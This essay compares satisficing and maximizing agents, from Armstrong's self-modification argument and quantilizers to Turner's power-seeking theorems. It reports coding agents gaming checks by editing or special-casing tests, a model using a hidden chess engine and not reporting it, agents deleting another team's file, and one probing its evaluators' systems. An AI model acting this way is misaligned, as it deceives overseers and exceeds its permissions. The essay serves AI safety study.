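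Unfortunately, using a restricted resource often does little harm to the person using it, which is presumably one reason for restricting it. When a salesman pressures a customer, the customer bears a good deal of the harm and the salesman very little. If the salesman bore all of it, the company might not need a rule against pressuring customers.

Changing the prices doesn't help much as long as each unit costs the same as the last. If discount becomes the cheaper resource, the agent moves to (2, 10), where its margin is again 0. If the prices are equal, every act on the sloping side costs the same, so the agent needs some other way to choose among them. Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* discusses a problem of this kind, finding the cheapest nutritionally adequate diet. Suppose we add a rule that the diet may include at most two tins of tuna a week, because of the mercury.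 If tuna is the cheapest source of protein and two tins don't supply enough, the cheapest diet will contain exactly two tins.

The result is different if each extra unit takes more effort than the last. For example, the first unit of pressure might be a friendly reminder and the tenth an unpleasant hour on the phone. If the total effort is *p*² + 2*d*², the easiest way to make 12 sales is (8, 4), which takes 96, while (10, 2) and (6, 6) both take 108. The agent then has a margin of 2, even though it didn't consider the limits. If the company lowered the pressure limit to 9, the agent would still choose (8, 4), and its margin would fall to 1.

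Simon used the word "satisfice" broadly enough to cover both kinds of agent. In his lecture, he said that people can satisfice by finding the best solution in a simplified model of the world or a satisfactory solution in a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. The first seems more likely to violate a prohibition, because the best solution in a simplified model will often lie right at the model's limits, and the simplification may make those limits slightly wrong.

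### A satisficer that rewrites itself

An agent looking for the easiest way to reach a target might also consider getting something else to do the work. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) makes a well-known argument of this kind about AI systems that can rewrite their own programs.

Armstrong's satisficer has a utility function, which scores each outcome by how good it is. The agent meets its goal once its *expected* utility, the average over possible outcomes weighted by probability, reaches a target. If its utility is the number of paperclips it makes and its target is 9, it can stop when it is 90% sure it has made ten. It doesn't need to make more or keep recounting the ones it has.

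Now compare this agent with a maximizer that has the same utility function, *U*. The maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and the satisficer sometimes makes a different one. Writing *E* for the expected value, we get

*E*(*U* if a maximizer is in charge) ≥ *E*(*U* if a satisficer is in charge).

Suppose a satisficer has a complicated plan that would reach its target. Armstrong argues that it could instead turn itself into a maximizer and leave the planning to its new self. This would do at least as well, unless other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers. For a program that can edit itself, the edit might also be much simpler than the plan. Armstrong concludes that a satisficer is likely to be as dangerous as a maximizer unless its designers have very carefully ruled out changes like this.

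The inequality shows only that becoming a maximizer is good enough. To predict that the agent will become one, Armstrong also needs the claim that the change is *easier*, which matters only to an agent that prefers easy acts. His definition of a satisficer doesn't include that preference. An agent that takes the first satisfactory act it finds would rewrite itself only if it considered doing so before any other satisfactory act.

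A commenter asked why a satisficer wouldn't be satisfied to remain one. The reply was that becoming a maximizer would by itself meet the target, while remaining a satisficer might not, because an agent content just to be a satisficer would never get anything done. This explains why an agent below its target has to act, but not why it would become a maximizer rather than carry out its original plan.

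### Sally at the game show

Another commenter, BruceyB, described a case in which a satisficer does have a reason to change. Sally the Satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. The show starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10.

Sally knows that if she wins the toss as a satisficer, she will accept the 9 paperclips, because they meet her target. Her expected prize is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will hold out for the 10, and her expected prize will be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. That meets her target, so she rewrites herself.

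The arithmetic is right, and Armstrong added a mention of the case to his post. But Sally runs into trouble because she applies her target afresh at each step, so after a win she no longer takes into account that she needed the 10 paperclips to make up for a possible loss. Commenters noticed that she wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole strategy before the toss and keep to it. She could decide then to refuse the first offer.

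One reply was that a satisficer who chooses whole strategies would behave like a maximizer. It does in this game, because Sally's target of 9 is also the highest expected prize available. A sales agent with a target of 20 has no choice either. If Sally's target were 8.5, accepting the first offer would be good enough, and a commenter pointed out that when several strategies are good enough, the agent can use its original way of breaking ties. The case shows that some satisficers have a reason to bind their future selves, but it gives Sally no reason to become a maximizer in everything else she does.

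### Ties and capped utilities

The most relevant objection in the comments is that a satisficing agent isn't well defined until we know how it chooses between two acts that would both satisfy it. The commenter who raised it thought a good enough way of choosing might even make a satisficer safe. Someone replied that maximizers have the same problem, but ties between best acts are rare in the real world, while a satisficer may have a great many acts to choose from. Someone else suggested breaking the tie by speed, since people usually want satisfaction quickly. The answer was that such an agent maximizes speed, and the rule of taking the easiest act has the same problem.

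Other commenters thought that Armstrong had described the wrong kind of agent. On his definition, a satisficer with a target of 9 would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. A more natural definition caps the utility function, so that the agent values each paperclip up to the ninth and none after that. This agent would much rather make 9 paperclips for certain than take the gamble, which is almost worthless to it. It wouldn't want to hand over to a paperclip maximizer that might take the gamble. Even without such gambles, it would gain nothing from handing over, since it doesn't value the extra paperclips.

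Armstrong replied to a later version of this objection that an agent with capped utility is already a maximizer, with a bounded utility function. He and the objector agreed that they disagreed about little besides the word "satisficer". The title of his post is therefore wrong for a capped agent, but this offers little reassurance, because when sales depend partly on luck, a capped sales agent goes to (10, 10) anyway, and its margin is 0 without any rewriting.

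One possible fix is to require that the agent's expected utility never fall below the target again, which would give it a reason to avoid risky successors. A reply in the thread pointed out that the agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off once it reached the target, because it would then never learn anything that lowered its expected utility.

### What survives of the argument

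Satisficers don't generally want to become maximizers. Sally does because of a peculiar game and a flaw in how she applies her target. A satisficer with several ways to reach its target has no reason to prefer becoming a maximizer, and a capped agent is at most indifferent to it.

A weaker claim still holds, that a target doesn't rule out a satisficer becoming a maximizer. LessWrong's entry on mild optimization points out that a threshold that permits a colossal project to paint one car pink will probably permit a maximizer too. The entry calls satisficing *reflectively consistent* but not *reflectively stable*. A satisficer that examines its own way of choosing will approve of it, but it will also approve of a maximizer's, so nothing holds it to its present design.

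Whether a satisficer would become a maximizer depends on how it chooses among satisfactory acts. Armstrong's conclusion is most plausible for an agent that takes the easiest one, but even for that agent, maximizing may not be the easiest option. One commenter suggested that a satisficer might make modest requests that people are likely to grant rather than try to take over the world, which would provoke opposition. An agent that wants a few paperclips may well find it easier to ask for them than to design a successor. Armstrong's argument is stronger when the task is hard and help is readily available.

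Several commenters noted that the agent could also build a separate maximizer instead of editing itself, and that this maximizer might carry on after the satisficer had met its goal. In the sales example, suppose the agent can phone a contractor who sells as much as the rules allow, and the call takes 1 unit of effort. The contractor goes to (10, 10) and makes 20 sales. Making the call is therefore good enough, and it takes much less effort than the 14 units the agent would need to do the work itself at (10, 2). The result could be even worse with a contractor who doesn't know the rules and might break them.

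The agent's choice depends on whose costs it counts. If it must also count the pressure and discount that the contractor uses, at the usual prices, the call costs 1 + 10 + 20 = 31, and the agent will do the work itself. LessWrong's entry suggests a similar rule for advanced AI, which would count the effort of anything the agent builds as the agent's own. The entry treats how to do this as an open problem, and a comment under Armstrong's post says that writing a rule against unleashing "a maximiser or something similar" is very tricky. The sales agent's accounts are simple enough for the rule to work, but once the agent stops phoning the contractor, it returns to its cheapest option, (10, 2), where its margin is still 0.

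## Coding agents that only need the tests to pass

Programmers check code with *unit tests*, short programs that run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected answers. People who ask an AI agent to fix a bug often count the job as done once every test passes. The agent gets no extra credit for a quicker or tidier fix, so it only has to reach a threshold. Researchers can also record everything a coding agent does, which lets them observe how it behaves with this kind of goal.

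Much of their work concerns *reward hacking*, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as meeting a task's checks while violating its intent. In some of the clearest experiments, the agent has no honest way to reach its target.

### A target of 22 sales

Suppose the company raises the sales agent's target from 12 to 22 and leaves the limits on pressure and discount at 10. The best permitted act, (10, 10), sells only 20. The satisfactory set is therefore empty, so the agent must miss its target or break a rule.

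| Act (pressure, discount) | Sales | Reaches 22? | Breaks a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | no | no |
| (10, 10) | 20 | no | no |
| (11, 11) | 22 | yes | yes, both limits by 1 |
| (12, 10) | 22 | yes | yes, the pressure limit by 2 |

No permitted act reaches the target here, so the agent will miss the target if it ranks the rules higher and break the rules if it ranks the target higher. Satisficing means accepting an act that reaches the target, and it doesn't include a ranking of the two. "Sell as much as you can within the rules" is safer in this respect than "Sell 22 and keep to the rules", because it makes clear that the rules come first.

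Simon's searcher would lower its target after enough failures, which would eventually bring it to 20 sales and (10, 10). But a coding agent usually can't lower its target, because somebody else wrote the tests.

An agent that puts the rules first still has a choice. On a pass-or-fail scale, selling 20 is no better than selling nothing, so it could stop at once and tell the company that 22 is out of reach. Or it could try to miss the target by as little as possible, which would take it to (10, 10) and a margin of 0.

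### Tests that contradict the specification

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, deliberately put coding agents in this position. They took tasks from two established benchmarks and used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the specification, the written description of what the code should do. In the *one-off* version, a single test requires the wrong answer, such as 5 where the specification implies 4. In the *conflicting* version, the tests require both 4 and 5 for the same input.

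The agents were told to put the specification first, so any agent that passed the tests must have disobeyed the instructions. The researchers could therefore use the pass rate, ideally 0%, as the cheating rate, without reading each transcript to judge whether the agent had cheated.

One set of 349 tasks came from SWE-bench, which asks for bug fixes in real open-source projects. Zhong and colleagues kept a task only if both the project's own fix and the unchanged code failed the altered tests. Another 103 tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming puzzles. Agents could open and edit the test files, as programmers usually can, but were told not to change them. They could submit up to ten times and learned after each attempt which tests had failed.

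OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off bug fixes. Anthropic's models cheated less often, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 at 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 48%. Cheating was much rarer on the puzzles, and GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles.

Some of the one-off cases may be misunderstandings. A programmer might reasonably trust a test that contradicts a bug report. Opus 4.1 once justified following a wrong test by citing compatibility with older software, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had made up an excuse or misread the task. Tests that require two different answers to the same question are much harder to misunderstand, yet GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the bug fixes with such tests.

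The Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, which the instructions expressly forbade. OpenAI's models often left the tests unchanged and wrote code that handled them as special cases. This is a nearest unblocked strategy, because it obeys the ban on editing but still violates the specification.

### Making it clear what comes first

Zhong and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions on the conflicting puzzles. The loosest told the agent to both follow the specification and pass all the tests, without changing them. The agent couldn't do all of this because the tests contradicted each other, so it had to disobey some part of the instructions, with no guidance about which. The second version dropped the demand to pass. The third added that a correct program mattered more than passing flawed tests. The strictest told the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed test,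 and not to shape its code around the tests.

GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under each of the two loosest versions of the instructions. Under the strictest version, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The instructions did not significantly affect how well the agents did on the original puzzles, so the drop in cheating seems to have come with little loss of performance.

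Strict instructions helped much less with the bug fixes, lowering GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting version from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Part of the reason may be that the agents could not follow the instruction to stop. The researchers' software made them continue for a fixed number of turns and reported every failed submission. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit a phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run, GPT-5's rate dropped from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%.

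This is like giving the sales agent a form for reporting that 22 sales can't be done. The change in GPT-5's behaviour suggests that it often cheated because it had no accepted way to fail, and that it didn't firmly rank the tests above its instructions. This explanation fits Opus 4.1 much less well, because its behaviour changed much less when it had the same option.

Restricting access to the tests also made cheating harder. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read but not edit the tests preserved their performance on those tasks and blocked the most common cheating method for models such as Opus 4.1, though other methods still worked.

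An agent may also cheat because it doesn't know where the limit is. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment that tested the "ability" of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by having it play a top chess program. A chess engine was available on the same computer. Astra used it in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned it in its final report. Hoang thought a model trained to use tools could fairly regard them as part of its ability, so he added a definition limiting "ability" to the model's own reasoning. Astra then played five games without the engine and lost them all.

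Astra accepted failure once the prohibition was clear, a striking change, though five games is a small sample. It is less clear why Astra didn't mention the engine in the first 20 games. It may have been hiding something or seen nothing worth mentioning.

Clear prohibitions don't always have this effect. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, describes tests of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under stricter instructions. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the systems that ran the test. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* reports that four models given an impossible sorting task often cheated despite an explicit ban. The agents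 often wrote that they were taking a dishonest route to avoid failing.

### Cheating rates in 2026

Models newer than those tested in ImpossibleBench still cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cybersecurity tasks in which they must find a hidden string of characters, so they either succeed or fail. AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat. In ImpossibleBench, stronger models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating, and thinks the details of a model's training matter a great deal.

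AISI also created an impossible task by accident, through a mistake in the setup. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI had never asked the model to do anything outside the task, but it apparently had a goal it couldn't reach and no strong reason to give up.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents running on six leading models. The instructions set a clear threshold by stating that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before agents could see any work by teammates, 33% cheated.

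Vaid also found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat was recorded as accepted, 94% of them cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". A model therefore doesn't have a fixed ranking of rules and targets. A teammate's example may change how the agent understands the rules, or it may only lead the agent to consider the cheat early in its search.

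The security company Gray Swan launched a public comparison of recent models in December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the rates, including several reported by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
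| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, but they clearly show that some current models cheat far more than others on the same tasks.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and GPT-5's 54% are not directly comparable, so they do not show that OpenAI has almost solved the problem. Gray Swan describes its scenarios as ordinary tasks, so an agent may well have an honest way to complete them. It also defines cheating more broadly. According to Faisal, the definition includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal.

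The scenarios also may not all have threshold goals. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, so it is hard for outsiders to tell which ones do. In the example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. If the request named an amount of space, the agent had a threshold and found one large file that would meet it. If the request was to free as much as possible, the agent was maximizing, like the sales agent that tries to make every sale it can.

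### One word short

People also break rules to reach targets, and in one experiment researchers could see how far short of the target participants had fallen. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 students seven letters at a time and one minute to make as many words as they could. One group was told to do their best, a second had a goal of nine words per round, and a third had the same goal plus $2 for each round they met it. Only about a tenth of the people in an earlier trial had made that many words, so most students missed the goal in most rounds.

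After seven rounds, the students checked their own work with dictionaries and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made at least nine valid words. They put their workbooks and answer sheets in separate sealed boxes, and the students with a cash goal paid themselves from an envelope. The students thought nobody could connect their claims with their work, but a final round had used different letters for each student, which let the researchers match each answer sheet to its workbook without learning anyone's name.

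In the group doing their best, 10.5% of students claimed at least once to have made nine words when they hadn't. The figure was 22.7% for students with only a goal and 30.2% for those with a goal and money. The difference between the two goal groups was not statistically significant, so money may not have mattered much.

Schweitzer and colleagues then looked only at rounds in which students made exactly eight valid words. Students doing their best falsely claimed nine words in 4 of 27 rounds (15%), those with only a goal in 10 of 29 (34%), and those with money at stake in 16 of 33 (48%).

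Some of these claims were probably honest mistakes. The researchers checked for this by counting students who claimed fewer than nine words after making nine or more, since nobody had a reason to do that deliberately. Errors in the two directions were about equally common in the group doing their best, but students in the goal groups overstated their results significantly more than they understated them.

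Students with goals behaved as if they were weighing honesty against the target. Students who lied in some rounds and told the truth in others had made an average of 7.46 words when they lied and 5.00 when they admitted falling short. A student who always put honesty first would never lie, and one who always put the target first would be as likely to lie after making five words as after eight. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that students lied more when they came close because small lies are easier to justify and near misses are more painful to admit.

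A sales agent that weighed things the same way might break the rules to reach a target of 22 sales, because it would need to exceed the limits by only 2 in total. If the target were 40, it would need to exceed them by 20 and might give up. A target slightly out of reach could therefore be more dangerous than one far out of reach.

There is a possible parallel in ImpossibleBench, where agents cheated more on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a hard task takes time to understand even for an agent trying to cheat. Agents may also cheat more on easy tasks because they can get everything else right and fail only a single bad test. This second explanation is speculative, since nobody has shown that a near miss affects a language model as it affects a student.

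The students told to do their best were in effect told to maximize, and they lied least. But this isn't good evidence that maximizers are more honest, because these students had no goal of nine words and so had little reason to lie about reaching it. They might have exaggerated if the researchers had asked how many words they had made.

### Trained to pass

A pass-or-fail task doesn't make an agent a satisficer. Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, and if only passing earns reward, training favours the behaviour most likely to pass. A trained coding agent may therefore resemble the sales agent that went to (10, 10) for the best chance of making 12 sales.

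Impossible tasks don't show whether an agent is a satisficer or is maximizing its chance of passing. An honest attempt has no chance of passing, which is too low even for a satisficer that would settle for 95%. A better test would offer an honest method that works 95% of the time and a forbidden one that always works. The satisficer would not need to cheat, but the maximizer would have a reason to.

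Efroni's approach comes closer to this. It plants shortcuts in ordinary computing tasks and automatically detects whether an agent takes one. Unlike the altered tests in ImpossibleBench, a planted shortcut needn't rule out an honest solution. But the method records only whether a run used the shortcut, not how close an honest solution came to breaking a rule.

Suppose the agent in Gray Swan's storage example has to free 9,000 megabytes and may not delete anything that another team is using. It could delete its own old files, or a large unlabelled file that no one has opened for a month. If that file turns out to be abandoned, both choices reach the target and neither breaks the rule. A cheating rate would count both runs as honest, but the second is much closer to a violation, because the agent would have broken the rule if another team had still been using the file.

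## Choosing at random among the acts that are good enough

An agent that takes the first satisfactory act it finds, or the one that needs the least effort, can end up at a limit because of its search order or its preference for saving effort. Choosing at random among the satisfactory acts would remove that influence. The AI researcher Alexander Turner has analysed a satisficer that does this, giving every option above a threshold the same chance. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* also chooses at random, but only from the best-scoring part of a model of ordinary behaviour.

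### A draw from the triangle

In the sales example, Turner's satisficer picks a random point from the triangle of acts that make at least 12 sales within the rules. The triangle has an area of 32, so the chance that the point lands in any region of it is that region's area divided by 32.

An act with a margin of at least 1 keeps both pressure and discount at 9 or below. These acts fill a smaller triangle with corners at (9, 3), (3, 9) and (9, 9). Its legs are 6 long, so its area is 18. The agent therefore takes a borderline act with probability 1 − 18/32, or 43.75%.

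That is better than the cheapest act, (10, 2), which has no margin. The random agent will practically never have a margin of exactly 0, because acts with that margin lie on the sides of the triangle, which have no area. But its average margin is only about 1.3, whereas (6, 6) would have given it 4.

Suppose again that the company has misread the law and the true limit on pressure is 9. The part of the triangle with pressure above 9 has an area of 7.5, so the agent breaks the law 23.4% of the time. If it draws a new act every day, it has a 74% chance of breaking the law at least once in a five-day week. If it draws once and repeats that act all week, the chance falls to 23.4%, but after a bad draw it would break the law every day.

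### Quantilizers and their bound

Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016, while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety. The design starts from a *base distribution*, which gives each act a probability, such as the chance that a human in the same job would do it. The agent ranks the acts by score and draws one at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of the distribution. Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that a quantilizer with *q* = 1 imitates the base distribution. As *q* shrinks towards 0, it turns into a maximizer that chooses among the acts that have nonzero probability in the base distribution.

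Suppose human salespeople use 100 different pitches, each 1% of the time. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 keeps only the ten that sell best and uses each of them 10% of the time, ten times as often as the salespeople do.

More generally, let *D*(*a*) be the probability of act *a* under the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. Acts inside the top fraction get *D*(*a*)/*q*, and acts outside it get 0. An act that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left, which is never more than *D*(*a*)/*q*. So for every act,

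*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Now suppose each act also has a cost *c*(*a*), which is never negative and which nobody has told the agent about. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all acts gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of the base)/*q*.

*New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, states that the average cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and that of a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

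The bound is useful because it holds even if the designers don't know what the costs are. If breaking a rule counts as a cost of 1, the expected cost is the probability of breaking it, so the bound limits that probability even for a rule nobody remembered to write down. The limit is low if the people the agent imitates rarely break the rule.

Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm scores better. If an agent may make no act more than ten times as likely as it was originally, it does best by making the highest-scoring acts ten times as likely, which is what a 0.1-quantilizer does.

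The random draw is essential. In the sales example, any single point has probability 0 under a smooth base distribution, so an agent that always takes one point makes it infinitely more likely than the base distribution does, and all the hidden cost could lie at that point. Carey notes that this can happen to any agent that settles on one act, including one that maximizes a weighted sum of its score and its resemblance to human behaviour.

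MIRI adds that quantilizers may avoid Armstrong's worry about satisficers that become maximizers, because an agent that can reach a target by building a maximizer can't necessarily use one to draw from a base distribution. If a human would build a maximizer one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000. But this protection disappears if the act is common. If a tenth of salespeople already phone the contractor who makes 20 sales, a 0.1-quantilizer will phone him every time.

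### What the bound is worth to the sales agent

Turner's satisficer is a quantilizer in this example. Its base distribution is uniform over the permitted square, which has an area of 100, and the triangle is the best-selling 32% of the square. Borderline acts make up 19% of the square, so the bound on the chance of choosing one is 0.19/0.32, or 59%. The actual chance is only 43.75%, because some borderline acts, such as (9.5, 1), sell too little to be in the top 32%.

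Here is what happens with other values of *q* and the same uniform base:

| *q* | Fewest sales accepted | Average sales | Chance of a borderline act | Bound on that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0 | 19% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 13.3 | 36% | 38% |
| 0.32 | 12 | 14.7 | 44% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 15.5 | 17.0 | 69% | over 100% |
| 0.02 | 18 | 18.7 | 100% | over 100% |

A bound over 100% rules nothing out, so the agent has lost its guarantee by the time *q* falls to 0.1. By *q* = 0.02, it accepts only borderline acts, though it still chooses among them at random.

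A better base distribution would help much more than a slightly larger *q*. If the agent imitated experienced salespeople who took borderline acts only 2% of the time, the bound at *q* = 0.32 would fall from 59% to 6.25%. Real salespeople probably do stay away from the limits most of the time, for reasons that may not be in any rulebook. Turner's satisficer chooses at random, as a quantilizer does, but its uniform distribution reflects none of that caution, so it lacks the base distribution that does most to make a quantilizer safe.

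### When breaking the rule pays

A LessWrong post, *explained simply quantilizers*, describes quantilizers as picking from many mild acts and very few extreme ones, so they are very unlikely to choose an extreme one. This depends on what share of the best-scoring acts is extreme.

Suppose 1% of human sales pitches contain a lie, and those pitches sell best. A 0.1-quantilizer then lies in 10% of its pitches, the most the bound allows, and a 0.01-quantilizer lies in all of them. If lying made no difference to sales, both would lie about 1% of the time. The bound is therefore weakest in the problems that Liu and colleagues call tempting, where a forbidden policy earns more than any permitted one.

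A coding task with contradictory tests would be harder still. If a base model cheats on 5% of its attempts at such an impossible task, only those attempts pass, so they rank above all the honest ones. A 0.1-quantilizer would then cheat half the time and a 0.05-quantilizer would always cheat, whereas plain imitation would keep the rate at 5%.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study a similar problem in which some states are *corrupt*, meaning the agent may observe the wrong reward there. Their agent wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold, goes there and stays. Its long-run loss is small if corrupt states are a small fraction of all states.

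They also calculate that the threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, should be 1 minus the square root of the fraction of states that are corrupt. If 1% of states are corrupt, the threshold is 0.9, and if 25% are, it is 0.5. A higher threshold can be worse. Suppose 10 of 1,000 states are corrupt and falsely show a perfect reward, while the true rewards of the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1. About 99 honest states pass a threshold of 0.9, along with the 10 corrupt ones, so the agent picks a corrupt state about 9% of the time. Only about 10 honest states pass a threshold of 0.99, so the agent picks a corrupt state half the time.

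### Where the guarantee fails

Carey splits what the designer wants into an explicit reward, which the agent can see, and an implicit reward, which it can't. Human demonstrations must lose no more than some amount *k* on the implicit reward, on average. Carey then looks for the strategy with the best guaranteed performance.

If the implicit reward has a ceiling but no floor, a quantilizer with a suitable *q* is the best choice. If it has a floor but no ceiling, either plain imitation or plain maximizing has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. If it has neither, only imitation has any guarantee.

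The last case can arise even though the demonstrations do well on average. Suppose half the human acts do 100 units of hidden good and the other half do 100 units of hidden harm, so that the average is 0 and the demonstrations look harmless. If the harmful half happens to sell better, a 0.5-quantilizer keeps all the harm and discards the good that offset it. Prohibitions usually avoid this problem, because keeping a rule earns no hidden bonus that could offset a violation elsewhere.

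Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading explicit rewards. In one, the agent controlled a one-legged hopper that was meant to move forward, but the explicit reward was for leaning forward. An agent trained to maximize that reward leaned until it fell over. In a pinball game, the explicit reward was the score, and the maximizing agent learned to trap the ball between two bumpers so that it bounced indefinitely. Carey assumed that the designer would dislike this trick. In the third task, a car earned reward for being far to the right, so the maximizing agent stayed on the right-hand hill and never drove to the finish.

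The quantilizers, which learned from recorded human play, beat the maximizers in all three tasks by the designer's true standard. A 0.01-quantilizer also did much better than plain imitation with the hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and in pinball, the only task in which the theory offered a guarantee. These results don't refute the theory, because the agents learned from a limited number of examples and so only approximated true quantilizers. But they do suggest that imitating people may sometimes be the better choice when the aim is to avoid a forbidden trick.

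MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. The factor of 1/*q* applies to each draw, so with *q* = 0.1, three draws can make a particular sequence of acts 1,000 times as likely. For example, a fraud might have three steps, each of which an ordinary salesperson would take one time in ten. If the choices are independent, the salesperson completes the fraud one time in 1,000. If each step is also the top tenth, by sales, of what salespeople do at that point, the quantilizer completes the fraud every time.

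Drawing a whole plan at once brings the factor back to 10. But the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps, and Jobst Heitzig, who works on agents that don't maximize, has warned that choosing randomly among them all may be computationally intractable in complex settings.

### Ten limits, or fifty

The sales agent has only two limits, and most jobs have more. Suppose an agent has *n* limits and no target, so nothing draws it towards the limits. Suppose also that its distance from each limit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, independently of the others. The chance that it stays at least 1 away from a given limit is 0.9, so the chance that it does so for all of them is 0.9 to the power *n*.

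| Number of limits | Chance of a margin of at least 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 81% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

With two limits, this is the sales agent's permitted square, where 81% of acts are interior. With fifty limits, an agent choosing at random will almost certainly be close to breaking at least one, though far from most of them, because each added limit is another it could be near.

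These figures assume that the distances are independent, which makes them too pessimistic for many real jobs. A salesman who is scrupulous about describing the product is probably scrupulous about describing the warranty too. If all fifty distances rose and fell together, the agent would keep its margin 90% of the time, however many limits there were. Many rules also forbid acts, such as arson, that are far from anything a randomly chosen sales pitch would involve.

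Suppose instead that an agent imitating human behaviour comes close to each of fifty limits only 1% of the time, again independently. It stays clear of all fifty 61% of the time, which is far better than 0.5%, but comes close to at least one the other 39%. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.32 that uses this agent as its base therefore has no guarantee of avoiding borderline acts, because 39% divided by 0.32 is more than 100%. A base distribution can look very safe when a designer checks one rule at a time and still allow only weak selection for high-scoring acts if the guarantee is to hold.

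### Counting cherries and apples

Turner worries that random satisficers will tend to seek power. He argues that an agent that keeps its options open can bring about more outcomes than one that doesn't, so a random choice among outcomes will tend to favour those that require options or resources.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the reasoning with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is worth the most in two of the six possible orders, so a maximizer goes left in those two and right in the other four.

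A random satisficer with a threshold of 7 does the same, since only the outcome worth 10 passes. With a threshold of 3, two outcomes pass, and no order makes Pac-Man more likely to die than to survive. In two of the six orders, both passing outcomes are fruit, so he always survives. In the other four, one is a fruit and the other is death, so he survives half the time.

Turner and Tadepalli call a way of making decisions *retargetable* if changing its settings can redirect it from one group of outcomes to another. Here the settings are the values of the outcomes. If death is worth the most, swapping its value with the cherry's sends Pac-Man to the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's sends him to the apple. They prove that if every setting that favours the first group has *n* such variants that favour the second, with no variant counted twice, then at least *n* times as many settings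 favour the second group as the first. An agent that always runs into the ghost, whatever the outcomes are worth, isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* covers quantilizers with a uniform base distribution.

One possible objection is that this argument proves too much, because an agent that behaves randomly is usually harmless. For example, pressing random buttons in Pac-Man doesn't get a player far. Turner replies that choosing random *actions* is very different from choosing a random *outcome* and then working out how to reach it.

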